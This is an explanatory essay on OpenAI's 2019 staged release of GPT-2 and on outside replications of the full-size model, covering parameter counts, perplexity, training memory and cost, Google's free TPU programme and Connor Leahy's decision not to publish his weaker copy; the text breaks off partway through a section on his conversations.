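# Independent replications of GPT-2 in 2019 and the limits of one laboratory's withholding

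## What OpenAI withheld in 2019 and what it published

GPT-2 is a language model, a computer program that continues a piece of text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, announced it on 14 February 2019 in a web post, *Better language models and their implications*. The post said that OpenAI would not publish the full version, for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI instead released a much smaller version and a paper on how it had built both. The paper was public, and some people outside OpenAI set out to build the full version themselves. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model of the same size and decided not to publish it. Two recent master's students at Brown University in the United States trained one and put it online. OpenAI released its full version in November 2019. The episode still bears on the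 question of how long one developer can keep a model out of circulation when others can build the same thing.

### Language models, parameters and weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. After "The capital of France is", for example, a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To write, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper OpenAI released with the announcement, reports that GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens and works with up to 1,024 tokens of text at a time. The model can also be used to score existing text. The probability of a passage is the probability of its first token, times that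 of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on.

The model turns text into probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Parameters are the numbers in that chain that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. They start out as random values. A training program feeds in real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the right answers are the same text shifted by one token, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, explains in its description of the smallest GPT-2.

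According to *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an online calculator, 38.6 million of that smallest version's 124.4 million parameters form a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Nearly all the others are in a stack of layers, with 28.3 million in the parts that relate each token to earlier ones and 56.7 million in the parts that then process each token separately.

The weights are the file that holds the finished parameters. At four bytes per parameter, the weights of the full-size GPT-2 take up about six gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Anyone who has the file can use the model without having trained it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's later report on the episode, lists what a holder can do. They can generate text straight away, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further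 on chosen text so that it writes in that style. They can also adapt it to a particular task, often with less data and computing power than starting from scratch would need, or study its inner workings and biases. Anyone who has copied the file can continue to do all of this, whatever the developer later decides.

The paper gives readers only a recipe. To get a working model, they must collect the text, write the training program and find computers to run it on. Replication here means training a new model from scratch to match the one described. The new model starts from different random values and usually learns from somewhat different text, so its weights will differ from the original's. Its performance may match the original's or fall well short, and a builder who has never had the original needs a published figure to check against.

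### Perplexity and the four sizes

The usual figure is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and take the negative logarithm of it. This is the prediction loss: zero for a token the model was certain of, and larger the more the token surprised it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

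perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that average, 4, is the perplexity. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens each time would have the same perplexity. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1, and a model that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary equal probability would score 50,257. Perplexities are comparable only if they come from the same text and average over the same unit. Radford and colleagues averaged over each test's customary unit, often words, so their numbers differ from an average over GPT-2's tokens.

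Radford and colleagues trained four models on the same data. The table gives each model's size and two of its reported perplexities. WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a sentence that people can complete only after reading at least 50 tokens of preceding text. Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token.

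| First reported size | Corrected size | Layers | Width | Perplexity, WikiText-103 | Perplexity, LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 37.50 | 35.13 |
| 345 million | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 26.37 | 15.60 |
| 762 million | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 22.05 | 10.87 |
| 1,542 million | 1,558 million | 48 | 1,600 | 17.48 | 8.63 |

OpenAI released the model in the first row in February and withheld the other three. Perplexity on LAMBADA differs by a factor of four between the first row and the last. This difference matters for judging replications, because a model can have as many parameters as the full-size GPT-2 and still predict text no better than the small one. But perplexity does not measure how well a text deceives a reader, which was OpenAI's concern.

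The two columns of sizes describe the same models. OpenAI still used the old counts in May 2019, but by August it had added a note to its code repository that the original counts "were wrong due to an error", without naming the error. The corrections add 7, 10, 12 and 16 million parameters, or about 9,000 to 10,000 for each unit of width. The original counts may have left out that many rows of the vocabulary table, since each row holds as many numbers as the model is wide, but this is a guess from the arithmetic. People went on using both sets of figures, so "117M" and "124M" mean the same model, and "1.5B", for 1.5 billion, covers either count of the largest.

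### The inventory

In February 2019 OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper, which described the models' design, the method and the test results. It also released the weights of the 117-million-parameter model and the sampling code, which runs a model to produce text. OpenAI put unfiltered samples of the full-size model's writing in its code repository so that outsiders could see what the withheld model produced without being able to run it.

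OpenAI withheld the weights of the three larger models, the training code, and WebText, the collection of web pages on which it had trained all four models. Without the training code, small details of even the published material were unclear. In *Dropout?*, simeneide, a user of Hugging Face's site, searched OpenAI's published code for dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a model during training. The user could not find it, then realised that the code covered only prediction.

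OpenAI withheld WebText, the dataset used to train GPT-2, but described how it was made. Radford and colleagues collected links that users of Reddit, a discussion site, had posted and that had earned at least three "karma", Reddit's points for approval. This gave 45 million links. They left out links posted after December 2017, extracted the text from the pages with two tools that they named, and removed duplicates and everything from Wikipedia. Slightly over 8 million documents remained, totalling 40 gigabytes of text. Radford and colleagues gave less detail about the training. They reported the batch size (how many stretches of text the model sees between two adjustments of its parameters), but for the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, they wrote only that they had tuned it by hand for each model. They did not report how long they had trained.

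OpenAI released more of GPT-2 as 2019 went on. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and the notes to its code said that it was "still considering release of the larger models". In May, OpenAI updated the original post to describe its approach as staged release, which it defined as the gradual release of a family of models over time, with pauses in which people can assess each model's properties, discuss what it means for society and look at the effects of the last release before the next. It released the second model with that update, the third in August and the full-size model, which completed the series, in November. Solaiman and colleagues later described the February decision as the first step of a staged release, though the documents from February are more tentative.

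While OpenAI withheld the larger models from the public, it began sharing them in May with partners who studied misuse and detection. Some partners signed a non-commercial agreement and received the models, while others could generate text with them through a secure interface.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI named four malicious uses for GPT-2: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. It said there might be others it could not foresee. People were already doing all four without GPT-2, but a program that writes passable text removes the cost of paying someone to write it. OpenAI grouped GPT-2 with synthetic images, audio and video as technologies that were making disinformation cheaper.

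OpenAI's evidence for withholding the full-size model was the quality of its writing. On subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, the model produced a reasonable sample about half the time. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI also noted that someone could fine-tune the model on Amazon reviews and then ask for a review with a given number of stars, which is close to a method for generating fake reviews. OpenAI reported no actual cases and based its decision on a forecast of misuse.

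Radford and colleagues sounded more reserved in the paper. They judged the model's performance on tasks it had not been specifically trained for "still far from use-able" for practical purposes, and its summaries of news articles scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. The two assessments can both be right, because a spammer needs plausible text rather than an accurate summary. A success rate of one half is enough if a person discards the failures.

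OpenAI called the partial release "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Its charter, from the year before, had predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and OpenAI presented GPT-2 as a possible early instance. Researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long argued over when to publish dangerous findings. OpenAI expected AI researchers to need the same argument eventually, and part of its purpose was to give them a case to study, which the partial release could do even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

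### The claim that replication tests

OpenAI also acknowledged in the announcement that "some researchers have the technical capacity to reproduce and open source our results". There was little reason to doubt this, since OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its previous model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data, and the paper listed the few changes to the design. Solaiman and colleagues later wrote that "security through obscurity" could not work as a strategy once OpenAI had described the model and released the small version, because motivated people could replicate the results anyway.

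OpenAI claimed only that its strategy "limits the initial set of organizations who may choose to do this" and gave the AI community more time to discuss what models like GPT-2 would mean. It never claimed that withholding would keep such models out of the world.

The reasoning behind the first claim is simple. If the weights are public, anyone with a suitable computer can run the full-size model on the first day. If they are not, the first outsiders to have the model are those who can train it themselves. OpenAI called these organisations, which suggests groups with staff and money. How much this limits access depends on how many such groups there are, how quickly they work and what they decide to do with the result. If a student could train the model in his spare time, the limit would be weaker. The second claim requires a delay long enough for the discussion to take place, and people who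 use that time for it.

OpenAI did not say how many organisations could follow or how many months the delay might last, and it had no figures for either. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged in November that before the announcement they had been unsure whether other laboratories would develop and publish similar systems, and how fast. Even afterwards they were largely unable to find out how far other people's replications had come, because researchers tend to keep their results private until they publish.

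## What it takes to rebuild a withheld language model

Anyone who wanted to build a full-size GPT-2 before November 2019 needed an architecture, a tokeniser, a large body of text, a training program with good settings, a great deal of computing power, and the skill to combine them. OpenAI could not withhold the computing power or the skill, and it had disclosed part of the rest.

Besides Leahy and the Brown students, a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a model of GPT-2's size. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presents this model, Grover, which writes news articles and which the team built to study how to detect such articles. The largest Grover has GPT-2's architecture, with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and the team published its training code.

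| Input | What OpenAI disclosed | What an outsider could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | All of it, in the paper and the sampling code | No substitute needed |
| Tokeniser | All of it, with the smallest model | No substitute needed |
| Training text | The recipe and, from May, a small sample | A new collection following the same recipe |
| Training code | None | Their own code, or Grover's |
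| Settings | The batch size, but not the learning rate | Guesses, or Grover's settings |
| Computing power | Neither training time nor cost | Rented or free machines |
| Skill | The paper's account of the method | Other people's code, and trial and error |

### Architecture and tokeniser

The sampling code for the smallest model contains every step that turns tokens into probabilities. An outsider could get the full-size design by changing a few numbers in that code, mainly by setting the number of layers to 48 and the width to 1,600.

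The parameter count offers a check on the result. In every layer, the part that relates a token to earlier ones uses four square tables of numbers, 1,600 by 1,600. The part that processes each token separately stretches its 1,600 numbers to 6,400 and then squeezes them back, which takes two tables, each four times as large as one of the square ones. Together they hold 4 + 8 = 12 times the square of the width, so the 48 layers come to

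12 × 48 × 1,600² = 1,474,560,000 parameters.

The vocabulary table, with a row of 1,600 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens, adds 80.4 million parameters. Another table, with a row for each of the 1,024 positions in the text, adds 1.6 million, and smaller terms add 1.0 million. The total is 1,557,611,200, which matches OpenAI's corrected figure of 1,558 million. OpenAI's first count was 16 million too low, so a perfect copy would have seemed too large when checked against it.

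A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-2's uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Applying the method to different text produces different vocabularies. OpenAI could hardly withhold the tokeniser, because nobody can run even the small model without it. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown report in *OpenGPT-2*, their account of the work, that they used the released tokeniser, and Zellers and colleagues adopted the same vocabulary for Grover.

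### The training text

OpenAI described how it built WebText in enough detail for outsiders to follow. Public archives of Reddit posts supply the links, and free software extracts the text from the pages. The resulting text still differs from OpenAI's, partly because web pages change and disappear. Leahy noted in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had used only one of OpenAI's two extraction tools and had collected newer links.

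OpenAI's data cleaning was harder to copy. Extracted pages contain menus, cookie notices, near-duplicates and fragments, and researchers have to decide what to remove. Gokaslan and colleagues could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's because OpenAI had said little about its own.

In May OpenAI published a sample of WebText for research on detecting machine-written text. The Brown group counted 260,000 documents in it, about 3 per cent of the whole, and found that all were between 40 and 1,024 tokens long. GPT-2 can take in at most 1,024 tokens at once, so the limits may come from the way OpenAI prepared the sample rather than from WebText itself.

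Collecting text on this scale costs money too. Zellers and colleagues took 120 gigabytes of news, three times the volume of WebText, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The processing used $10,000 of cloud credits.

### Fitting the model into memory

Training the full-size GPT-2 takes far more memory than the six gigabytes its weights fill. The program also stores a gradient for each parameter, a number that gives the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the loss. The optimiser, which uses the gradients to adjust the parameters, must store more data.

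Adam, one of the most popular optimisers, keeps two extra values per parameter, as Shazeer and Stern (2018), in *Adafactor*, explain. The first is a running average of recent gradients, known as momentum, which smooths the direction of travel. The second is a running average of their squares. Adam divides each step by the square root of this second average, so that a parameter whose gradients are always large does not take correspondingly large steps. Parameter, gradient and two averages make four values. At 32-bit precision each takes four bytes:

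4 values × 4 bytes × 1.558 billion = 24.9 gigabytes.

Google designed its TPU chips for this kind of arithmetic. A single core of the third generation, the TPU v3, has 16 gigabytes of memory. The Adam optimizer needs about one and a half times that much.

The usual mixed-precision method, which computes with 16-bit numbers, still needs 16 bytes per parameter, according to *ZeRO*, a 2019 Microsoft paper by Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues. The working parameters and the gradients shrink to two bytes each, but the optimiser keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameters along with its two 32-bit averages. Leahy reported that Adam would not fit on a TPU v3 even at 16-bit precision, and that he had "no idea" how OpenAI had managed it.

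These sums leave out the intermediate results that a program must keep between making a prediction and adjusting the parameters. Rajbhandari and colleagues put them at about 60 gigabytes for GPT-2 when the program processes 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each at once. The program can discard most of these results and recompute them when needed, which reduces the memory to about 8 gigabytes but adds a third to the computation.

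The simplest way to spread training over many chips is to give each one a full copy of the model and its own share of the texts, so adding chips does not reduce the memory each copy needs. According to the Microsoft group, this method ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters on graphics chips (GPUs, the main alternative to TPUs) with 32 gigabytes each. The full-size GPT-2 was just past that limit. Builders can also split the model across chips, but then the chips must constantly exchange results, and the programming is harder.

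Shazeer and Stern had already offered another way out. Most of a model's parameters sit in rectangular tables, and Adam keeps an average of squared gradients for every cell. Their optimiser, Adafactor, keeps only the sum of each row and the sum of each column, and estimates a cell's value from them:

estimate for a cell = row sum × column sum ÷ grand total.

In a table with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 6 in the bottom row, the row sums are 3 and 9, the column sums are 4 and 8, and the total is 12. The formula gives 9 × 8 ÷ 12 = 6 for the bottom right cell, which is correct. Its values for the other three cells are also correct, because the bottom row is three times the top row. If the last cell held 2 instead of 6, the formula would give 1.5 for both cells in the top row and 2.5 for both in the bottom row, which is only roughly right.

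For one of GPT-2's tables of 1,600 by 6,400, Adam stores 10.24 million averages of squares, while Adafactor stores 8,000 sums. Shazeer and Stern also showed how to drop momentum. With both changes, the optimiser's records for the full-size model shrink from 12.5 gigabytes to about 9 megabytes. The parameters and gradients still need 12.5 gigabytes, which leaves little of a core's 16 gigabytes for intermediate results, so each core can work on only a few texts at a time. Zellers and colleagues, who chose Adafactor because of Adam's memory use, spread 512 texts over 256 cores, two to a core.

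Leahy also used Adafactor. Shazeer and Stern had found that it performed comparably to Adam on English–German translation, but that is a different task from GPT-2's. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, describes Adafactor as a straightforward replacement in some settings and one that "requires careful tuning" in others. A builder who switched from Adam could not be sure that the same settings would still work.

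### The missing settings

Leahy reported that he could not find out how OpenAI had used dropout or how it had changed the learning rate during training. Another outsider had looked for dropout in the published code and not found it. Leahy also had to guess how OpenAI had joined short texts into stretches of equal length, and assumed that an end-of-text marker separated them. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times, without success, to reach the GPT-2 paper's authors about details of the model and its evaluation.

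The learning rate shows why such gaps matter. If it is too high, each adjustment overshoots and the model gets worse, and if it is too low, the builder runs out of computing time before the model has learned much. Builders often raise the rate gradually at the start, which they call warm-up, and lower it later.

Models with the same architecture can perform very differently depending on their training settings, as Shazeer and Stern found with a translation model. They scored it with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches human ones. With warm-up, turning momentum off made almost no difference. Without warm-up, the model scored 23.1 with momentum and 0.1 without it. Capping the size of each adjustment at a threshold of 1 largely restored the score, but a threshold of 2 did not help.

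Dropout can matter too, though less dramatically. It discourages a model from memorising text it sees repeatedly, but it can limit what a model learns when there is plenty of text. Weights & Biases' *Pretraining a 124 M Parameter GPT 2 Language Model*, an outsider's account, recalls that ALBERT's developers got significantly better results after removing dropout from their slimmed-down version of Google's language model BERT. Poor cleaning harms a model more slowly, since a model trained on website menus and cookie notices uses part of its capacity to predict them.

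A builder can tell from a bad perplexity that something is wrong, but not what. To find the cause, the builder has to change one setting and train again, and at full size each attempt occupies hundreds of cores for days. With less compute, a builder could first train the smallest version and compare it with the weights OpenAI had released. That would catch gross errors, but OpenAI had tuned the learning rate by hand for each size, so a setting that worked for the small model might fail for the large one.

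Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but his model scored far worse. In his *Addendum* (2019) he wrote that the differences in setup and settings had "made a significant difference". The Brown group reused Grover's code, left its settings largely unchanged, and reported perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most tests. The two groups also trained on different text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the settings. Still, it suggests that a tested training program was among the most useful things OpenAI withheld, and that withholding it achieved less once Zellers and colleagues had published their own for Grover.

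### How much skill it took

Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if replication was difficult and required specialised knowledge. They cited their own replication, by two master's students with no experience in language modelling, as evidence that it did not require such knowledge. Leahy, an undergraduate, had never used a TPU or worked with a transformer, the type of architecture GPT-2 uses. He estimated that he spent about 200 hours on the project, and many of his difficulties came from Google's software and its documentation.

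Both cases make the task look somewhat easier than it was. The Brown students started from working code by a more experienced group. Leahy wrote his own, and his scores show what could go wrong. People who fail also tend not to publish. Still, OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, although it did not say how large their models were or how well they performed.

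### What OpenAI's training run cost

OpenAI's announcement does not specify the hardware or the cost. Synced (2019), a news site covering AI, relayed a report in *The Register* that OpenAI had used 256 TPU v3 cores, which rented for $256 an hour, but had not said how long it used them.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was working elsewhere by 2019, supplied a duration much later. In a note of January 2026, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Karpathy put the run at 32 TPU v3s for 168 hours at $8 an hour each:

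32 × 168 × $8 = $43,008.

The two accounts agree on the price. They also agree on the hardware, since a TPU v3 here means a unit of eight cores, and 32 units have 256 cores. Only Karpathy reports that training took a week. He was comparing the price with the roughly $73 he now needed to train a model of similar quality.

The price per core-hour also varied. Karpathy's figures imply $1, while Zellers and colleagues used 30 cents. At that rate, their two weeks on 256 cores cost about $25,000, and a one-week run like OpenAI's would have cost about $13,000. Gokaslan and colleagues valued their own run at about $50,000.

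Each of these figures covers a single successful run. OpenAI also had to pay researchers and run the experiments that led to the design. Someone repeating the work could skip much of that, because the paper had already shown that the design worked. In 2019, the computing cost somewhere between the price of a small car and the price of an expensive one. Few students could afford that, but a company or a well-funded propaganda operation could.

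### Free computing from Google

Neither Leahy nor the Brown students had to pay for their TPUs. In May 2017, Google had announced the TensorFlow Research Cloud, with 1,000 TPUs that researchers could use free of charge. Zak Stone, the Google product manager who wrote the announcement, *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud* (Stone, 2017), said that the programme was not limited to academia and that Google especially encouraged people with "non-traditional backgrounds" to apply. Google would assess applications as they came in, looking for the most creative and ambitious, and grant limited computing time. It expected successful applicants to give feedback on the TPUs and to share their research through papers, open-source code, blog posts or other open media.

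Stone was still presenting the programme this way two years later. According to the description of his October 2019 conference talk from the technology publisher O'Reilly (2019), the programme gave large amounts of computing to "researchers, students, and hobbyists".

Google's staff seem to have been generous and informal. Leahy recalled that whenever he ran short of computing power he "casually mentioned it" to them, and they usually gave him what he asked for. He had no funding and was not asked for formal qualifications. He twice received a pod, a large block of TPUs connected so that they can train one model together, and the larger pod had 512 cores. The outsider whose account Weights & Biases published already had 55 separate TPUs, or 440 cores, when he e-mailed the programme to ask for a pod.

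Google warns in its *FAQ* on the programme, now the TPU Research Cloud, that participants must still pay for data storage and for the ordinary virtual machines that control the TPUs, but describes these costs as "generally minimal". Leahy spent 600 to 800 euros on cloud services, including the work of preparing his dataset. A student could pay that himself, whereas without the grant the bill would have been tens of thousands of dollars.

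Google does not appear to have commented publicly on what the two groups did with its TPUs. The closest thing to a statement came from the Brown group, which thanked the programme and said its support was "in no way an endorsement of our views".

### Could Google have acted as a gatekeeper?

Every full-size model in this account ran on Google's hardware: Leahy's, the Brown group's, the largest Grover and, if *The Register* was right, OpenAI's own. Zellers and colleagues thank Stone and Google's Cloud TPU team for help with their computing. Google was therefore in contact with each of these builders before anyone outside OpenAI had a full-size model.

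Google could also have set conditions. It chose whom to admit to the free programme and how much computing to give them, and Leahy had to ask for more before he could train at full size. Google's staff could have asked what he planned to train and what he would do with the weights, and could have made the larger grant depend on his answers.

In its 2017 terms, Google instead asked participants to share their work, but it did not require them to release the weights. Participants could meet the expectation by publishing code and a blog post while keeping the model private. According to its current FAQ, Google also requires participants to follow its AI Principles, the company's published rules for its own work on AI. Stone's announcement contains no such condition, and it is unclear whether Google had added one by 2019. Such a rule would at least give staff a ground for refusing a project.

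To use such a power, Google would have needed to know what people were training. Leahy was also using his TPUs to recognise features in images of neurons, for a project at the Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry, and it is unclear from his account how much he told the staff about GPT-2. Google would also have needed a reason to act. It had not promised to support OpenAI's policy, and OpenAI had not publicly asked for its help. In its announcement, OpenAI urged governments to consider monitoring the spread of AI technologies, but did not ask anything of companies that rent out computing power.

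A refusal would have stopped only people who had no other way to get computing power. Anyone with $13,000 to $50,000 could rent the machines, and Gokaslan and colleagues pointed out that slower methods cost much less. GPUs were another option. Nvidia, which makes them, trained an 8.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 in the summer of 2019, and in October Rajbhandari and colleagues described a method for training models of up to 13 billion parameters on GPUs without splitting the models up.

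Google could probably have delayed Leahy and the Brown group by refusing them free computing, perhaps until they found another sponsor. It could not have done much about a spammer or a government with its own budget, who were closer to what OpenAI feared. But a spammer has reason to keep a trained model private, while researchers on free computing have promised to share their work, and one published copy is enough to supply everyone else. The staff of a free computing programme therefore had more influence over the narrower goal of keeping full-size weights off the internet than their small part in the story suggests.

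## Connor Leahy's replication and his decision not to publish it

Google supplied the computing power for Leahy's model, but nothing in his account suggests that its staff tried to influence what he did with it. On 6 June 2019 he announced that he had rebuilt the full-size GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone talked him out of it. A week later he announced that he would keep it private. In between he had learned that his model predicted text much worse than OpenAI's, but he gave a different reason for changing his mind, one that would have applied equally to a perfect copy.

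### The build

Leahy was a third-year computer science student at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time. He did most of the work in April and May in a university computer lab, using an old laptop to write and run his code on Google's cloud machines. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he guessed that his 200 hours were more than such a project usually takes, because he had to learn so much from scratch. He paid 600 to 800 euros for cloud services, most of which probably went on the training text. Ecosyste.ms' *GPT2* reproduces a 2024 version of his code's documentation, in which he put the cost of downloading and processing that text at about 500 euros.

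Leahy spent some of the hours on a fault in Google's software. Google first lent him several separate second-generation TPUs, which he planned to join into one large machine. According to the documentation for TensorFlow, the Google software he used to program them, he could do this by giving the program a list of TPUs. His code ran on one TPU but crashed on two. After hours of looking for his own mistake, he read TensorFlow's source code and found that nobody had written the feature. He could avoid the problem by using a pod, whose TPUs come already connected, but he depended on Google to lend him one. Google lent him two pods. He trained a mid-sized model for a week on the first, which had 256 second-generation cores, and the full-size model for about a week on the second, a v3-512 pod with 512 third-generation cores.

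The second pod was preemptible, meaning Google could take it back at any time, and the training run had interruptions. Even so, a shortage of hardware cannot explain Leahy's results. The pod had twice as many cores as OpenAI had reportedly used, and if OpenAI's run also lasted a week, as Karpathy later reported, Leahy used up to twice as much computing time.

### Departures from OpenAI's method

When he announced the model, Leahy listed the differences he knew of. They included his optimiser, his newer links, his single extraction tool, and his guesses about dropout and the learning rate. The defaults in his code illustrate such guesses, with dropout set at 10% and a learning rate that rises for the first 2,000 training steps and then falls along a cosine curve.

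Leahy's program joined short texts together to fill GPT-2's stretches of 1,024 tokens, but a stretch made of unrelated texts can teach a model little about how the parts of a long text relate. In a change of his own, he wrote an input program called "longbiased", which 70 per cent of the time took only texts of at least 512 tokens. His model therefore trained on long pages more often than it would have if the program had picked pages evenly. He described the change as a bit of "artistic freedom" and did not explain what he expected from it, though he probably wanted more coherent long passages. He also discarded texts of fewer than about 20 tokens and replaced variant forms of characters with standard ones.

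Leahy also made the finished model harder to judge by not deliberately keeping any text out of training to test it on afterwards. Developers normally set some aside, but he wrote that he "didn't see much reason" to do so. He trained on all of his texts longer than 512 tokens, and some shorter texts went unused only because he had forgotten to include them.

### The scores

On 6 June Leahy believed that his model was about as good as OpenAI's. Wen relayed his reasons in *A junior student cracked an incredible AI model on his own*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Leahy said the two models were the same size, used similar training data and computing power, and produced output of similar quality. Only the quality of the output was evidence of how well the model worked, and Leahy was relying on text samples and his own measurements to judge it.

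Both the test results and the samples were unreliable. In his *Addendum* of 13 June, Leahy admitted to several "rookie mistakes". He had let training text and test text mix, which inflates a model's scores because training has already raised the probability of those words. He had also used measures whose mathematics he did not understand. The samples came from a version of the model saved about halfway through training, so they may have made the finished model look worse than it was, but he had not taken the time to check. He had seen that he had as much hardware as OpenAI and that his code was as close to the paper as he could make it. He wrote that he then "got cold feet once I realized what I was sitting on".

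With OpenAI's help, he then obtained perplexities on three standard tests: LAMBADA, WikiText-2 (a smaller relative of the Wikipedia collection WikiText-103) and the Penn Treebank (PTB), which consists of newspaper text. Lower perplexity is better.

| Test | OpenAI's full-size GPT-2 | Leahy's model | Leahy's figure divided by OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 2.3 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 12.7 |
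| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 | 5.5 |

Dividing 1 by a perplexity gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the right answer. On LAMBADA that is about 12 per cent for OpenAI's model and 0.9 per cent for Leahy's. OpenAI's smallest model had a perplexity of 35.13 on LAMBADA. Leahy's perplexity was three times as high, even though his model had more than twelve times as many parameters.

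Leahy concluded that his model was probably less dangerous than even OpenAI's smallest one, which OpenAI had released in February. He was judging its ability to write, which perplexity does not measure directly, but the LAMBADA result supports him. People can solve LAMBADA's passages only by reading well back into the text, and his model fell furthest behind on this test. It may therefore have made poor use of distant context, although the longbiased input was presumably meant to improve this.

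He also wrote in June that he thought he had found the "quirks" holding the model back and that they were easy to fix. This now looks too confident, because he warned users in the later documentation that he had never matched the original's performance with this code, did not know why, and could not find a bug that would explain it. The cause could be the optimiser, the training text, a setting or a programming error.

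### Accounts that call it a success

Many descriptions of the episode still credit Leahy with rebuilding GPT-2. Wen wrote that Leahy had "cracked" OpenAI's secret, but this was before the scores came out, and Wen was repeating what Leahy himself believed. Later writers could have checked the scores. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in November that students in Munich and at Brown had "replicated GPT-2", although OpenAI had helped to establish how far the Munich model fell short. "Replicated" is defensible if it means only that someone trained a new model to the same design, but most readers will take it to mean that the new model performed as well as the original.

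A more recent profile, Improve the News Foundation's *Connor Leahy*, says he "reverse-engineered" GPT-2. Reverse-engineering means taking a finished product apart to work out how it was built, but Leahy did not have the full-size model. He followed a published description, guessed at the missing details, and produced a much weaker model.

Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), of Salesforce, worded their account more carefully in *Pretrained AI Models*. They wrote in September that a student had "purportedly reproduced" GPT-2 but had not released his model for verification. They could have expressed stronger doubt, since Leahy's poor scores had been public for three months, but they were right to point out that nobody could verify the model. When a builder keeps a model private, everyone else has to take his word for what it can do. For a week in June, people believed Leahy's claim of success,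 which a proper test would have disproved.

After the correction, Leahy's project still showed that an undergraduate with no funding could obtain the computing power, write the code and train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but not that he could match OpenAI's results. Anyone who cited his model in June as proof that withholding GPT-2 was futile was relying on a copy that did not work.

### What Leahy did publish

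Leahy later withheld only the weights of the full-size model. When he announced his replication, he published the training code, instructions for collecting the data, samples of the full-size model's writing, and the weights of two smaller models. One was a version of OpenAI's smallest model, which he had trained on a single TPU for a week and described as weaker than the original. The other, which he called PrettyBig, was slightly larger than the 345-million-parameter model that OpenAI had released in May, so he described it as "technically" the largest GPT-2 model available to the public.

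Leahy left all of this online when he decided to hold back the full-size model. By the standard he adopted a week later, publishing PrettyBig had already gone slightly past the limit OpenAI had set. The code could have mattered more, because OpenAI had withheld its own. Leahy's code ran, but anyone who used it unchanged on a borrowed pod could expect another weak model.

### His case for release

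Leahy published his reasons on the same day as the technical account, in *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*, an essay of about 11,000 words.

Leahy started from the hacker's principle that information should be free, and OpenAI's decision had angered him, according to Wen. On this principle, people should normally publish, and anyone who withholds something owes others a reason. Leahy was willing to listen to reasons against publishing, so he could not rely on the principle alone and also argued that release would do good.

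That argument began with the claim that society would have to face the problem of machine-written falsehoods, and that people should publicize it and look for solutions instead of fearing it. Leahy thought GPT-2 might push people to deal better with the misinformation they already saw online. OpenAI also wanted public discussion and had given this as a reason for delay, but the two sides disagreed about what would make people adapt. OpenAI offered a warning, some samples and a small model, while Leahy wanted to let people use the full-size model.

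He also doubted that detection software could solve the problem for everyone. People who let a program decide which texts are trustworthy have only moved their trust from their own judgement to the program. If that is right, OpenAI's plan to lend the larger models to selected detection researchers could help only up to a point. The public would still have to learn scepticism, and that was a reason to let people see what the technology could do.

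Leahy's claims justified publishing the weights only if the extra awareness from a public full-size model outweighed the extra harm, given that samples and smaller models were already available. Neither he nor OpenAI had measurements of either. The benefit also depended on the model writing well, because people would not learn to distrust online text from a model that wrote worse than one already public. The test results therefore removed most of the benefit of release along with most of the danger.

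Leahy opened the essay by calling himself "absolutely 100% open to the idea that I am wrong", and gave an e-mail address and a Twitter account for objections. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he promised to release the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". That gave people who wanted the model kept private 25 days to persuade him, and he alone would judge whether they had succeeded.

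### Two conversations

Leahy later wrote that he had read every comment, e-mail and message, and that many, perhaps most, of the people who responded fully supported him.

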